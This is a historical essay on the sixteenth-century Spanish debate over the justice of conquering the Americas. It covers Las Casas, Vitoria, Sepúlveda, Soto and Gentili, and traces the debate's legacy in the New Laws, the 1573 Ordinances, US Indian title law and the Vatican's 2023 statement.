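Las Casas's third and boldest argument was that the Indians who sacrificed human beings were in "probable error". In scholastic usage, a probable opinion is one that respectable authority supports, whether or not it is true. Las Casas argued that an opinion is probable in any nation if its wisest and most prudent people approve of it, and that ordinary people have no duty to ask the scholars of other nations whether their own are right. The Indians therefore could not be expected to believe the first Christian, or even the first several, who told them that sacrifice was a sin. They had still less reason to believe preachers who arrived with plunderers. He claimed only that human beings could not justly punish them, not that God would excuse them.

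He supported this with the history of peoples whom Sepúlveda admired. When Hannibal was threatening Rome, the Romans sacrificed a Gaulish man and woman and a Greek man and woman to appease the gods. Julius Caesar reported that the Gauls offered one human life to save another in sickness or war, and the geographer Strabo recorded human sacrifice in Spain. Las Casas concluded that almost every nation had once practised human sacrifice, and that natural reason had led them to it. He argued that people owe God everything, so the most precious gift they have, a human life, seems the most fitting. In the *Apologetic History* he went further, saying that the better people understood God's perfections, the greater the sacrifices they felt they owed him.

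Las Casas took two further examples from the Bible. God ordered Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Jephthah, a judge of Israel, sacrificed his daughter to keep a vow. Sepúlveda pointed out that God had stopped Abraham. Las Casas answered that Abraham did owe God the sacrifice, and that God stopped him out of mercy. He also noted that St Paul placed Jephthah among the saints. According to Carman, Vitoria had used the story of Abraham as Sepúlveda did, taking from St Augustine the view that God's intervention showed his displeasure at such sacrifices.

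Las Casas even said that, explicit divine and human commands aside, Sepúlveda could never prove beyond doubt that natural law forbids human sacrifice to the true God or to a god people believe to be true. This fits uneasily with calling the practice an error, because if sacrifice does not break natural law, the Indians were not mistaken about that law. He probably meant that its wrongness is not obvious to reason without revelation, which is enough to excuse people from punishment. But he sometimes wrote as if natural law did not forbid it.

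Las Casas's contemporaries found this hard to accept. Carman thinks that Soto, who generally agreed with him about the conquest, was reluctant to report the more radical claims in his summary of the debate. Sepúlveda mocked Soto for this, saying that he had seen the bad doctrine, shied away from it, and coloured and patched those passages. Vitoria, too, had said in 1539 that the Indians held very grave errors for which they had no probable reasons. The next generation at Salamanca received Las Casas's argument more favourably.

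Las Casas's historical examples are also weaker than he thought. Carman cites the historian James Rives, who accepts that the Carthaginians, some German tribes and perhaps some Celts practised human sacrifice, but says it was not a regular part of Greek or Roman religion in historical times. Las Casas mentioned that the Romans had tried to stop another people from practising it, which suggests that Roman wise men did not approve of it. His definition of a probable opinion helps his opponents too. Learned Spaniards had approved the conquest, so by the same standard an ordinary soldier who trusted them was also in probable error. Las Casas would have answered that the soldier had the Gospel and should have known better.

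More seriously, Las Casas's appeal to probable error rebuts only the argument for punishment. A traveller may stop a madman who is attacking a child, even though the madman is guilty of nothing. Similarly, a priest who sincerely believes that the gods demand a heart may be blameless, but his victim still dies. Las Casas can therefore answer Vitoria's fifth title only by pointing to the harm war does and the availability of gentler means.

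Sincere belief did affect how much harm a war to stop the sacrifices would do. Las Casas held that people who take their gods to be the true God have a duty to defend them, even if they die doing so, because a mistaken conscience binds as a correct one does. An invader who tried to stop the sacrifices would therefore face a whole people doing what it believed God required. Sepúlveda objected that if the Indians were right to defend their idols, they were also free from sin in worshipping them. Las Casas denied this. Following Aquinas, he said that a person with a mistaken conscience sins if he disobeys it and may still sin if he obeys it. He thought idolaters were damned either way, even though the Indians had a right to resist the Spaniards.

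### Once the sacrifices have stopped

By the time of Vitoria's lecture, the Spaniards had already ended public sacrifice in central Mexico. It therefore matters whether the crime took away the people's self-rule for good or only until they stopped committing it.

In Sepúlveda's view, the Indians would not regain the right to rule themselves by giving up human sacrifice. That would remove one ground for war, but their supposed inferiority would remain as another. Many of the peoples he wrote about may never have practised sacrifice, and he thought Spaniards should rule them too.

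Vitoria's title for war applies only to peoples who kill innocents. He had said in his lecture on temperance that once the reason for such a war ends, the victors may not prolong it or use it to seize goods and lands. In his 1539 lecture he allowed a new government where the rites could not otherwise be stopped, but he did not say when it should leave. Together, the two lectures imply that native rulers who abandoned sacrifice kept their authority, and that a Spanish governor whose only title was rescuing innocents had to hand power back. In practice, Spain could claim indefinitely that it was preventing a relapse.

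Las Casas held that the rulers kept their authority even while the sacrifices continued. Of the three writers, he defended their self-rule most fully, but he could promise the victims only that the missionaries would succeed quickly.

### Gentili and war against "brutes"

Alberico Gentili (1552–1608), an Italian Protestant who became regius professor of civil law at Oxford, went past Vitoria's limit. Grant (2019) compares the two men in *Francisco de Vitoria and Alberico Gentili on the Juridical Status of Native American Polities*. In *De Iure Belli* ("On the Law of War", 1598), Gentili often cited Vitoria with approval, and he denied that natural enmity, empty land or the superior rights of Christians could justify the conquest. But he declared the Spaniards' cause just when they made war on Indians whose "abominable lewdness" was a sin "contrary to human nature", and he called this a war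 "made as against brutes".

Gentili also mentioned in that sentence that the Indians killed men to eat them, which Vitoria too would have accepted as grounds for war. But Gentili listed this beside sexual offences and treated both as crimes against nature that anyone may punish. Vitoria had warned against grouping the two this way, because it lets a prince make war over acts with no victim to rescue.

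Gentili's case did not depend on the pope's authority, so Vitoria's arguments about papal jurisdiction did not affect it. In Grant's account, Gentili held that natural law bound all mankind in one society, and that peoples who broke it were outlaws from that society, like pirates. He blamed the Indians for what they did and, unlike Sepúlveda, did not think them naturally deficient. Grant connects the change with a new idea of sovereignty, which the French jurist Jean Bodin worked out in the 1560s and 1570s. Vitoria could treat Indian rulers as the formal equals of European princes because he imagined a world of overlapping jurisdictions. Gentili reserved full authority for sovereign princes in well-ordered states, and did not count Indian rulers among them.

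Vitoria's objection that every kingdom has such sinners still applies, and Gentili gave Spain no better claim to act as judge than France or England had. But neither Gentili nor Spain had to accept Vitoria's arguments, so the limit applied only to those who did.

Gentili's position should have been kinder to the Indians than Sepúlveda's in one respect. Gentili condemned their practices rather than an inferior nature they could not change, so a people that abandoned those practices ought to have returned to human society and recovered its self-rule. Grant finds no such recovery in Gentili's account, in which America was a lawless region without legitimate rulers, open for Europeans to appropriate. Few colonial founders took so extreme a view, but Grant thinks it influenced later justifications for taking the Indians' land.

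## Do the rights to travel, trade and preach undo the argument?

Vitoria denied that Spain could conquer the Indians for breaking the law of nature, a ground that Gentili later accepted. But he thought Spain might still come to rule peoples who were fully rational and did not harm their own subjects. The third part of his 1539 lecture includes six lawful titles to rule that could apply to such peoples: natural fellowship (which includes travel and trade), the spread of Christianity, the protection of converts, the pope's appointment of a Christian ruler over converts, the Indians' free choice of Spanish rule, and alliance. It also lists the rescue of innocent people and a doubtful title based on the Indians' supposed dullness. None of the first six depends on the Indians being inferior, so proving that they were true owners does not refute any of them.

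### The right to visit and trade

The first title comes from the law of nations. Vitoria argued that the Spaniards could travel to the Indians' lands and stay there as long as they did no harm, and he gave fourteen proofs of very uneven quality. The most important is that anyone could go where he liked when everything was still held in common, and peoples did not mean to end that freedom when they divided the earth. He also argued that all nations think it inhumane to mistreat visitors without cause, and that the Indians already let in other foreigners. Pagden notes in *Defending Empire* that St Augustine had allowed war over a refusal of passage, but that the general right seems to be Vitoria's own invention.

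Vitoria drew three further rights from it:

- Spaniards may trade, bringing goods the Indians lack and taking away gold and silver. Indian princes may not stop their subjects from trading with them, and Spanish princes may not stop it either.
- If the Indians let other foreigners dig for gold on common land or fish for pearls, they must let Spaniards do the same. Gold or pearls that belong to nobody go to the first person who takes them.
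- Children born in the Indies to resident Spaniards can claim citizenship there, and so can Spaniards who settle by marriage or in some other customary way, if they accept the burdens that other citizens bear.

The last of these is an odd support for an empire, because a Spaniard who became a citizen of Tlaxcala would owe its lords taxes and obedience. The second matters more, since it let Spaniards treat some of the wealth in the ground and rivers as ownerless, even though Vitoria had rejected the claim from discovery because the Indies already had owners.

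### From a refused guest to a conquered people

Refusing these rights wrongs the Spaniards, and a wrong (*iniuria*) is a just cause of war. Vitoria described how a refusal could end in conquest:

1. The Spaniards must first explain themselves and show by their conduct that they come as peaceful guests.
2. If the Indians still refuse and turn to force, the Spaniards may defend themselves and, if they are not safe otherwise, build forts.
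3. If they have suffered a wrong, they may go to war with their sovereign's authority.
4. If they cannot be safe in any other way, they may seize the Indians' cities and subject the inhabitants.
5. If the Indians ignore every assurance and keep trying to destroy them, the Spaniards may treat them as treacherous enemies. They may then take goods and captives and replace the native lords, in proportion to the wrong.

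After the third step Vitoria made an exception for fear. The Indians were timid, he said, and could very excusably fear strangely dressed, armed men who were much more powerful than they were. If they tried to drive the Spaniards out or even kill them, the Spaniards could defend themselves, doing as little harm as possible. Once the Spaniards were safe, they could not kill the Indians, plunder them or seize their cities. Vitoria thought such a war could be just on both sides, since the Spaniards were in the right and the Indians were excused by invincible ignorance. He compared the Indians to the French, who defended Burgundy in the honest belief that it was theirs, although Vitoria was certain it belonged to Charles V.

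The exception for fear protects the Indians less than it seems to. It rules out punishing them, but the fourth step allows the Spaniards to seize cities for their own safety even if the inhabitants are guilty of nothing. A people that never stopped being afraid could therefore lose its self-rule. The Spaniards could always have made themselves safe by going home, but Vitoria did not count this as an option because he thought they had a right to stay.

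Vitoria also required that the Spaniards act without fraud and not invent causes of war. If the Indians let the Spaniards trade in peace, the Spaniards had no more right to seize their property than to seize that of Christians. The conquests of Mexico and Peru fell well short of this standard, because in both the Spaniards wronged their hosts. Moctezuma, the ruler of the Mexica, received Cortés in Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and lodged him in a palace, and the Spaniards took him prisoner within days. In 1532 Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at a meeting that Atahualpa had agreed to attend.

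A justified war would not have given Spain a right to everything it took, either. Pagden quotes Vitoria's lecture on the law of war, where Vitoria says that a victor should return occupied territory and cities when peace comes, keeping only what is fair to cover his losses and punish the wrong. On those terms, a people could hardly lose its whole country in a quarrel over a closed harbour. At the end of the lecture on the Indies, Vitoria pointed out that the Portuguese traded very profitably with similar peoples without subjecting them.

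### Preaching and converts

The second title is the right to preach. If the Indians let missionaries speak freely, the Spaniards have no ground for war, whether or not anyone converts. But if the rulers or the people stop the preaching, the Spaniards may first reason with them, then preach against their will, and if necessary fight until preaching is safe. They may do the same if rulers kill or threaten converts. Vitoria thought such rulers wronged the preachers and kept their own subjects from salvation, which no ruler has a right to do. If nothing else works, the Spaniards may appoint new lords.

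Vitoria held that Indians who refused even to listen to peaceful preachers would sin mortally. No one else could enforce this duty, and only in that sense is Pagden right that they had no obligation to listen. Vitoria also held that a bare announcement of the faith did not oblige anyone to believe it. If Muslims had announced their religion in the same way, the Indians could not have known which was true. He doubted that anyone had yet preached to the Indians well enough to oblige them to believe, since he had heard of no miracles but of many scandals and cruel crimes.

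If the right to preach belongs to the law of nations, it should also have allowed Muslim missionaries into Spain. Pagden agrees with the historian Arthur Nussbaum that admitting them was unthinkable, but notes that Vitoria never says this and could not have said it consistently. Vitoria's position is less even-handed than this suggests, because he based the right first of all on Christ's command to preach to every creature, which gives Muslims no right to preach Islam.

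Vitoria's second title, the right to preach, also weakens his first, the right to travel and trade. To prevent quarrels, he let the pope bar rival Christian nations from both preaching and trading in the Indies. A French merchant could thus lose his natural right to trade there for the sake of peace, but an Indian prince who feared that foreign merchants would bring trouble could not keep them out unless they were already doing harm.

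The third title allows the Spaniards to protect converts whose princes use force or fear to make them return to idolatry. Vitoria based it on friendship as well as religion, since the converts had become the Spaniards' allies. It is similar to the right to rescue victims of human sacrifice.

The fourth title is harder to defend. Vitoria thought that if a large part of a people had become Christian, the pope could, for a reasonable cause, depose their unbelieving rulers and give them a Christian king, whether or not they asked for one. He said this held even if the Spaniards had converted them by threats, so long as they really were Christians. He reasoned that converts might lapse or suffer under a pagan ruler, and compared them to Christian slaves, whom the Church could free from unbelieving masters.

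But Vitoria had argued earlier in the lecture that unbelief does not take away anyone's right to rule and that the pope has no jurisdiction over unbelievers. He could reply that the pope was only using his authority over the baptised, freeing them from danger without punishing their lords. Even so, a ruler who had wronged nobody could lose his kingdom because Spaniards had frightened his subjects into baptism. This result is close to the view of Palacios Rubios, the jurist who drafted the Requirement, that unbelievers could forfeit their power over subjects who converted.

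### Free choice and the Tlaxcalan alliance

The last two titles depend on what the Indians decide. Under the sixth, rulers and people together freely accept the king of Spain because they have seen that the Spaniards govern prudently and humanely. Vitoria's precedent was the Franks, who deposed King Childeric in favour of Pepin. He also thought that a Christian majority could choose a Christian king for the whole state, against the wishes of the rest.

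Vitoria set strict conditions for the submissions that Spaniards claimed to have already received. A valid choice had to be free from fear and ignorance, and both the people and their lords had to make it, since the people could not replace their lords without a reasonable cause and the lords could not appoint a new king without the people. Pagden finds this title of voluntary choice hard to reconcile with Vitoria's 1528 lecture on civil power, in which he said that a commonwealth could not rid itself of established power even if all its members agreed.

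The seventh title is alliance. Vitoria said that Indian peoples sometimes fought lawful wars with one another, and the wronged side could call on the Spaniards for help and share the rewards of victory with them. He had heard that the Tlaxcalans did this against the Mexica. He added that the Romans had greatly enlarged their empire by helping their friends and allies.

Vitoria's title of aiding allies presupposes the Indians' public dominium. It also fits the facts better than the others, since many thousands of Tlaxcalans fought beside Cortés in 1521. But it holds only if the Mexica had wronged Tlaxcala, and even then it gives Spain a claim against the Mexica alone. It could not justify Spanish rule over the Caribbean islands or over the Tlaxcalans.

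### The charge that equal rights licensed conquest

Two legal scholars have argued that the first title undoes what Vitoria had conceded to the Indians. Robert A. Williams Jr., in *The American Indian in Western Legal Thought* (1990), holds that Vitoria built his law of nations from European norms, and so gave Europeans a systematic and largely secular ground for conquering peoples who lived by different ones. Antony Anghie argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2004) that Vitoria exposed the Indians to punishment by recognising them as rational. Because they have reason, the law of nations binds them, but they do not live as it requires. Their ordinary conduct, such as keeping out strangers, then becomes a breach that Spain may correct by war.

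Much in Vitoria's text supports this charge. He said that if most of mankind had agreed on a rule for the common good, it would have the force of law even if the rest objected. His examples of such rules were that ambassadors are inviolable, that the sea is common to all, and that prisoners of war become slaves, so captured Indians could be enslaved under a rule they had never been asked to accept. He also held that a prince who fights a just war becomes the judge of his enemies. The king of Spain would therefore decide whether the Indians had wronged his subjects and what they should lose for it.

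Soto also thought that reason was enough to establish the law of nations, without an assembly. Yet he rejected the emperor's claim to rule the world partly because no general assembly of mankind had ever elected him. The two positions are compatible if the law of nations contains only what any reasonable person would accept. It is plausible that any reasonable person would accept the rule against harming peaceful guests, but much less plausible that they would accept a stranger's right to dig for gold.

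Anghie goes too far when he says that Vitoria's Indians cannot wage a just war and appear in his system only as violators of the law. Vitoria's seventh title depends on their waging lawful wars, and his exception for fear lets them fight the Spaniards without guilt. Anghie's argument about keeping out strangers does not need this claim.

### What Vitoria's defenders answer

One reply, found in the 1988 article *Francisco de Vitoria*, is that the titles are hypothetical, so the war in Mexico might have been just and the one in Peru unjust. Vitoria's heading for the third part supports this reading, since it concerns titles by which the Indians *could* have come under Spanish rule. But the article also concludes that the titles taken together clearly justify the Spanish conquest, which does not follow until someone shows that the conquerors met the conditions.

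Salas (2012), in *Francisco de Vitoria on the Ius Gentium and the American Indios*, reads the titles as limits on the crown. He argues that the only just ground for war was a breach of the law of nations, and that Vitoria thought none of the conditions for a just war existed in the Indies. His best evidence is Vitoria's 1534 letter to Miguel de Arcos about Peru, in which Vitoria wrote that he would not declare the conquerors innocent even if offered the archbishopric of Toledo for it.

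The lecture does not support the word "wholly". After explaining the right to preach, Vitoria said he had no doubt that the Spaniards had needed to use force to stay in the Americas, though he feared they had gone further than human and divine law allow. So he thought Spain had some just cause but had probably abused it. Salas's reading is persuasive, at least for Peru.

The stronger defence is that the rules applied to everyone. Pagden points out that the Salamanca theologians never divided peoples into civilised and barbarian, as some historians think Vitoria did. Vitoria said that the French and the Spanish could not lawfully keep each other out of their countries. By his reasoning, the French had as good a right to make war on Charles V as Charles had to make war on the Indians. The 1988 article reports a similar point from the legal historian Álvaro d'Ors, that Europeans who relied on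 these rights would have found it hard to turn away Indians who came to colonise them. In 1609 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius used Vitoria's arguments against the Spaniards and the Portuguese to defend Dutch trade in the East.

This answers the complaint that Vitoria wrote a special rule for Indians. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about the rule's effects, because no Indian people had ships that could reach Seville. Pagden also admits that the school may have prepared the way for the later division. The jurist Fernando Vázquez de Menchaca, whom its theologians influenced, traced the law of nations to the practice of most peoples "governed by customs and laws". Later writers could easily take this to mean only civilised peoples. In 1705 the German philosopher Christian Thomasius asked who was to decide which nations were civilised.

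The legal historian Martti Koskenniemi moved the criticism away from war in *Empire and International Law* (2011). He argued that the Spaniards' most lasting contribution was a language of private rights, including property and exchange, that could order relations worldwide without formal empire. If he is right, the dominium that protected an Indian's field was also part of the legal language Europeans came to use to justify their commercial power over other peoples.

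### How Vitoria's own side cut the rights down

Several of Vitoria's successors saw the weakness of the first title. Soto accepted that strangers could pass through a country but denied that this gave them any claim to its goods. Even if the Indians held their gold in common, he said, foreigners could not take it without the inhabitants' consent, just as the French could not come into Spain and take what they wanted. Pagden infers that, on this view, the Spaniards had been mining illegally and had to return what they had taken.

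Melchor Cano objected in 1546 that it would be absurd for any law to forbid a prince from controlling the passage of foreigners through his territory. He also denied that the right to travel covered the Spaniards in America. They might have had rights as travellers or ambassadors, he argued, but they had gone there as conquerors, and nobody would call Alexander the Great a traveller.

Soto kept more of the right to preach than Las Casas did. In his summary of the Valladolid speeches, he interrupted his account of Las Casas to distinguish two kinds of force that he thought Las Casas had confused. Many learned men, he wrote, held that Christians could force unbelievers to let them preach, but the case for forcing unbelievers to listen was much weaker. Las Casas rejected both kinds of force against a people that did not want the missionaries.

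Sepúlveda also claimed Vitoria's authority for his own side. Las Casas answered in the Latin *Apologia* that Vitoria had refuted the false titles in a very Catholic way but had been rather careless about some of the lawful ones. He thought Vitoria had relied on the conquerors' false reports and wanted to soften what the emperor's party had found harsh. Las Casas argued that Sepúlveda could not use Vitoria against the Indians, because Vitoria had spoken conditionally and the conditions were not true. The hypothetical reading of Vitoria was therefore in use within about a decade of the lecture. In his treatise on the treasures of Peru, Las Casas applied a rule like Soto's to the gold in Inca tombs. He said nobody could dig it up without permission from the Inca ruler or the dead men's heirs.

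Molina went furthest in rejecting the right to trade. He held that a community owns its harbours, rivers and other common things and, like a private owner, may refuse their use to outsiders who are not in serious need. He thought it had more reason to refuse if the outsiders looked powerful enough to be dangerous. Molina thus turned the exception Vitoria had made for frightened people into an ordinary right to refuse.

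Cláudia Teixeira, in the 2021 volume edited by Haar and colleagues, suggests a political motive for Molina's denial of a universal right to travel and trade. Molina taught in Portugal and discussed these rights in 1574–75 and again in 1593. The French had tried to found a colony in Brazil between 1555 and 1575, and such a right would have helped them against the Portuguese. If she is right, a rule that would have protected the Indians came partly from one empire's wish to keep out another. That motive has no bearing on whether Molina's argument is sound, but his rule could protect a Portuguese monopoly as well as a Mexican harbour.

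Later writers mostly took Molina's side. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf argued in 1672 that an owner must be the one to decide whether to share his property. He thought it crude to give every stranger a right to enter, whatever their numbers and purpose. In 1758 the Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel called the duty to trade "imperfect", meaning that others may ask a nation to trade but may not force it to.

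### Contradiction or weak guarantee

Vitoria's titles mostly do not contradict his defence of dominium. He had argued that sin, unbelief and dullness do not stop people from being owners, but owners could still lose what they had by wronging others, as Christian princes could lose cities and thrones. Under this defence, nobody could take the Indians' lands without a cause, and Spain still had to prove one. But the list of possible causes was long, and the Spanish king would judge his own subjects' complaints.

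In two places in the titles, though, Vitoria takes back part of what he had granted. The fourth title lets a lawful ruler who has done nothing wrong lose his throne because his subjects have changed their religion. The right to share in common gold and pearls treats a community's property as less fully owned than a private field, which weakens the public half of the dominium Vitoria had defended.

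Soto and Molina could correct the second fault without giving up any of Vitoria's account of who can own, because they applied it to communities as strictly as he applied it to individuals. Vitoria could have done the same. If a town owns its harbour, closing it wrongs a stranger only if he has some claim to use it, and wanting to trade does not give him one.

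## What the argument changed in law and practice

The arguments of Vitoria, Soto and Las Casas could protect Indians only if the crown turned those arguments into law and its officials obeyed, or if a colonist worried enough about his soul to return some of what he had taken. Vitoria's admirers often credit him with the New Laws of 1542, in which Charles V forbade the enslavement of Indians and the grant of new encomiendas.

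### Vitoria and the New Laws

Salamanca24horas' *La conmemoración del V Centenario de la Escuela de Salamanca* (2026) gives the usual account, in which Charles and the Cortes, the Castilian parliament, drew on Vitoria and his school to make the laws that freed the Indians.

Vitoria's lecture could have influenced the New Laws. He gave it in January 1539, Charles issued the laws in November 1542, and Charles respected him enough to consult him on other matters. But the emperor's recorded reaction to the lecture was to order the friars to stop discussing the subject. Davidson, in *The Rights of Indigenous Peoples in Early International Law*, overstates the connection by treating the lecture as Vitoria's answer to a question about baptism that Charles sent him in 1541, which would make it something like official advice given a year before the laws. Historians normally date the lecture to 1539,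 so it cannot have answered that question.

The content of the laws does not point to Vitoria either. Charles banned the enslavement of Indians even in war or rebellion, whereas Vitoria accepted that captives in a just war became slaves. Vitoria did not discuss the encomienda in his lecture, though it was the most controversial subject of the laws. Charles also called the Indians vassals of the Castilian crown, which assumed the title to rule that Vitoria had questioned. In the preamble he mentioned consulting prelates, knights and friars but named none of them.

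Las Casas is a likelier influence. In 1542 he told Charles's advisers at court about the killings he describes in the *Short Account* and urged them to abolish the encomienda. The Cortes petitioned Charles that year to stop the cruelties in the Indies, but it did not make the laws. Charles also had reasons of his own, since hereditary lords in America might have defied him. The ban on slavery was not new either, since he had issued one in 1530 and reversed it in 1534. Vitoria may have made doubts about the conquest more respectable among the people Charles consulted, but the evidence supports no stronger claim.

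The laws had mixed results. Colonists in Peru rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, the conqueror's brother, and killed the viceroy in 1546. Charles had already given way in October 1545, revoking the article that would have ended each encomienda on its holder's death. The ban on enslaving Indians lasted longer. From 1549 the royal judge Alonso López de Cerrato freed Indian slaves in Guatemala despite their owners' furious opposition. But in 1608 Philip III allowed soldiers in Chile to enslave Mapuche captives as rebels.

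### After Valladolid

In April 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests while his advisers considered whether they were just, a step few conquering rulers have taken. The order did little for people already at war with Spaniards. In Chile, Pedro de Valdivia founded Concepción that October and went on fighting the Mapuche until they killed him in 1553. In 1556 the crown gave the viceroy of Peru rules for new expeditions, which ended the suspension there.

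The judges at Valladolid never gave the joint ruling that might have made the halt permanent. At least one of them did not give his opinion until 1557, according to History Today. Little is known about how the judges worked, according to EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history. The historian Lewis Hanke found the opinion of one judge, a Doctor Anaya, who approved of conquest to spread the faith and stop the Indians' sins against nature, provided the king paid for the expeditions and chose good captains. Sepúlveda and Las Casas each claimed to have won.

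Las Casas succeeded in keeping Sepúlveda's dialogue out of print. The crown refused it a licence, and nobody published it until 1892. The crown also ordered officials to seize copies of Sepúlveda's printed *Apologia*. Colonists still knew what he had argued, and in 1554 the town council of Mexico voted him a gift of jewels and clothing. But the crown's censorship doesn't prove that it accepted Las Casas's principles, since in 1548 it had ordered officials to collect copies of his rules for confessors, which his enemies read as a denial of the king's right to the Indies.

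Las Casas's rules for confessors told priests to refuse absolution to conquerors and encomienda holders until they promised to give back what they had taken. Vitoria's conclusion that the Indians were true owners also supported restitution. Some encomienda holders in Peru did leave money or land in their wills to the Indians who had paid them tribute. Most did so after living on the tribute for decades, and they and their confessors decided how much they owed. Even so, these wills are some of the best evidence that the argument about ownership led anyone to return property.

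### The Ordinances of 1573

On 13 July 1573 Philip II issued a code for all future discoveries and settlements. He replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification", because he did not want the old word to excuse violence. Settlers were to make friends with the Indians, trade with them and win them over by preaching. If the Indians opposed a new town, the settlers had to explain that they had come to teach them, not to take their property. If the Indians still objected, the settlers could build the town anyway, as long as they took nothing that belonged to individual Indians and did no more harm than their own defence required.

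This resembles Vitoria's account of peaceful guests who may build forts if their hosts attack them. It protects private dominium much more than public dominium, because a people could not keep a foreign town off its territory. Las Casas had held that Spain needed a people's free consent before ruling them. Philip also let the leaders of new settlements grant encomiendas, so the old reward for conquest remained after the name changed.

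Juan de Oñate led colonists into New Mexico in 1598 under a contract based on the Ordinances. When soldiers went to Acoma, a Pueblo town on a high mesa, to get food, the inhabitants killed about a dozen of them. Oñate asked his friars what made a war just, and they gave him the theologians' standard conditions, which helped him justify an attack. In January 1599 his men stormed Acoma and killed several hundred people, and he sentenced many of the survivors to years of servitude. The same rules helped to convict him in 1614, when a court in Mexico found him guilty of excessive cruelty, among other charges, and banished him from New Mexico.

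Las Casas had advised restoring the Inca ruler, but in 1572 the viceroy of Peru, Francisco de Toledo, invaded the last Inca refuge and had its ruler, Túpac Amaru, beheaded in Cuzco. Toledo also organised the *mita*, a rotating labour draft that sent more than 13,000 Indian men a year to the silver mines of Potosí. Boast (2008), in *Felix Cohen and the Spanish Moment in Federal Indian Law*, points out that the crown's own ordinances provided for both the mita and the encomienda. This makes it hard to blame the oppression only on colonists who disobeyed a well-meaning king.

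Boast quotes the historian Henry Kamen, who thinks the professors' ideas guided Philip in 1573 but had "small influence on the real world", because the Spaniards still believed the empire existed to make a profit. This seems right about labour and government, but it leaves out the courts. Boast also cites research by Steve Stern showing that Andean Indians had a limited ability to sue royal officials and crown grantees. To bring such cases, they needed Spanish judges to treat them as people with rights of their own. Vitoria had defended that principle, though Palacios Rubios had accepted Indian ownership before him.

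### Felix Cohen and Indian title in the United States

In 1942 Felix Cohen (1907–1953), a lawyer at the US Department of the Interior, argued in *The Spanish Origin of Indian Rights in the Law of the United States* that the humane principles of American law on Indians followed "the teachings of Spanish theologians and the edicts of Spanish kings". He found four principles in both systems: equality of races before the law, tribal self-government, central control of Indian affairs, and government protection. In his view, these principles had entered American law through international law, through treaties that protected property rights acquired under Spain or Mexico, and through the actions of Indians themselves.

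Cohen's argument about international law depends on Chief Justice John Marshall's Supreme Court opinions. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), one side traced its title to purchases made directly from the Illinois and Piankeshaw Indians, and the other had bought the land from the United States. Marshall ruled for the buyer from the United States. He held that discovery gave a European nation title against other European nations, and the sole right to acquire the land from its inhabitants by purchase or conquest. The Indians remained rightful occupants, with a just claim to stay, but they could not sell to whomever they liked.

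Marshall wrote that the Indians' character and religion had given Europeans an excuse for treating them as "a people over whom the superior genius of Europe might claim an ascendency". This reasoning resembles Sepúlveda's, and Vitoria had rejected it, along with the claim from discovery. Marshall did not quite endorse it, but he said that a conqueror's courts cannot deny a title that rests on conquest. He cited Spain as a power that based its claims on discovery as well as on the pope's grant.

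Marshall came much closer to Vitoria in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832). Georgia had imprisoned a missionary, Samuel Worcester, for living among the Cherokees without a state licence, and Marshall held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. He now found it hard to see how people from one side of the globe could gain rights over the other side by discovering it. He reduced the discoverer's privilege to an exclusive right to buy whatever land the Indians were willing to sell. Relying on Vattel rather than Vitoria, he also wrote that a weak nation does not give up self-government by accepting a stronger one's protection. The ruling did not stop the US Army from driving the Cherokees west in 1838, and thousands died.

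Boast argues that Cohen wrote mainly to defend the Indian Reorganization Act of 1934, which he had helped to draft, against politicians who wanted to assimilate the Indians. The act restored tribal government after decades of federal attempts to break up the tribes, so self-government was hardly a principle handed down steadily from Spain. Boast grants only that Vitoria and other Spanish writers had some influence on international law, which had some influence on Marshall, who did much to create federal Indian law. Marshall's use of Vattel fits this cautious view, because Vattel belonged to the tradition Vitoria had influenced but disagreed with Vitoria on important points.

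Cohen's argument from treaties has firmer support. In the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo (1848), which transferred nearly half of Mexico to the United States, the Americans promised to respect the property of Mexicans, including the Pueblo Indians. American courts therefore had to apply Spanish and Mexican land law, which they did grudgingly. Between 1891 and 1904 the special court for these claims rejected about 94 per cent of the acreage claimed in New Mexico. Boast doubts that the land cases did much to bring Spanish ideas into federal Indian law.

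"Indian title" in American law is also weaker than the dominium that Vitoria defended, which at least allowed owners to demand restitution. Newcomb argues in *Newcomb on the Indian title of occupancy* that Indian title has to be understood in the context of the title claimed by a conquering sovereign. The Supreme Court's decision in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955) supports his point, since it held that the government need not pay compensation when it takes land held under an Indian title that Congress has not recognised.

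Vitoria rejected discovery as a title, but some modern writers mistakenly connect him with the discovery doctrine. Lind (2020), in *Doctrines of Discovery*, attributes to Cohen the view that Vitoria formulated a natural right of discovery that helped Europeans settle the American colonies. *Francisco Vitoria*, a University of Alaska Fairbanks teaching page, credits him with formalising the doctrine. The mistake is understandable, since the rights to travel, trade and preach that Vitoria defended did give newcomers other grounds for staying.

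### The Vatican's statement of 2023

Indigenous campaigners had asked the papacy for decades to revoke Alexander VI's bull. On 30 March 2023 two Vatican departments replied in the Holy See Press Office's *Joint Statement of the Dicasteries for Culture and Education* (2023). They described the "doctrine of discovery" much as Marshall had in 1823, as an exclusive right to extinguish indigenous peoples' title by purchase or conquest. They repudiated it and denied that it had ever been Catholic teaching. They also admitted that the fifteenth-century bulls "did not adequately reflect the equal dignity and rights of indigenous peoples", and asked for pardon. They did not formally revoke the bulls, and their statement is not binding on any court.

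The departments blamed colonial powers for manipulating the bulls for political purposes. This understates the role of Alexander VI, who explicitly granted the lands to Castile. They also quoted *Sublimis Deus* as proof that popes had defended the Indians' liberty and property. It is good evidence of what Paul III taught, but in 1538, under pressure from Charles V, he withdrew a companion letter that had threatened enslavers with excommunication.

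The Vatican departments included Pope Francis's appeal to Christians never again to accept that one culture is superior to others, or that coercing others is legitimate. Sepúlveda's argument depended on both ideas, but Vitoria and Soto had mainly attacked the legitimacy of coercion.

### The anniversary of 2026

Vitoria took up his chair on 7 September 1526, and the University of Salamanca celebrated the fifth centenary of the School of Salamanca in 2026. It planned about seventy events, which the rector, Juan Manuel Corchado, called "an act of justice" towards the professors, according to ABC Color's *España celebra los 500 años de la Escuela de Salamanca* (2026). In June the university gave Vitoria a posthumous doctorate.

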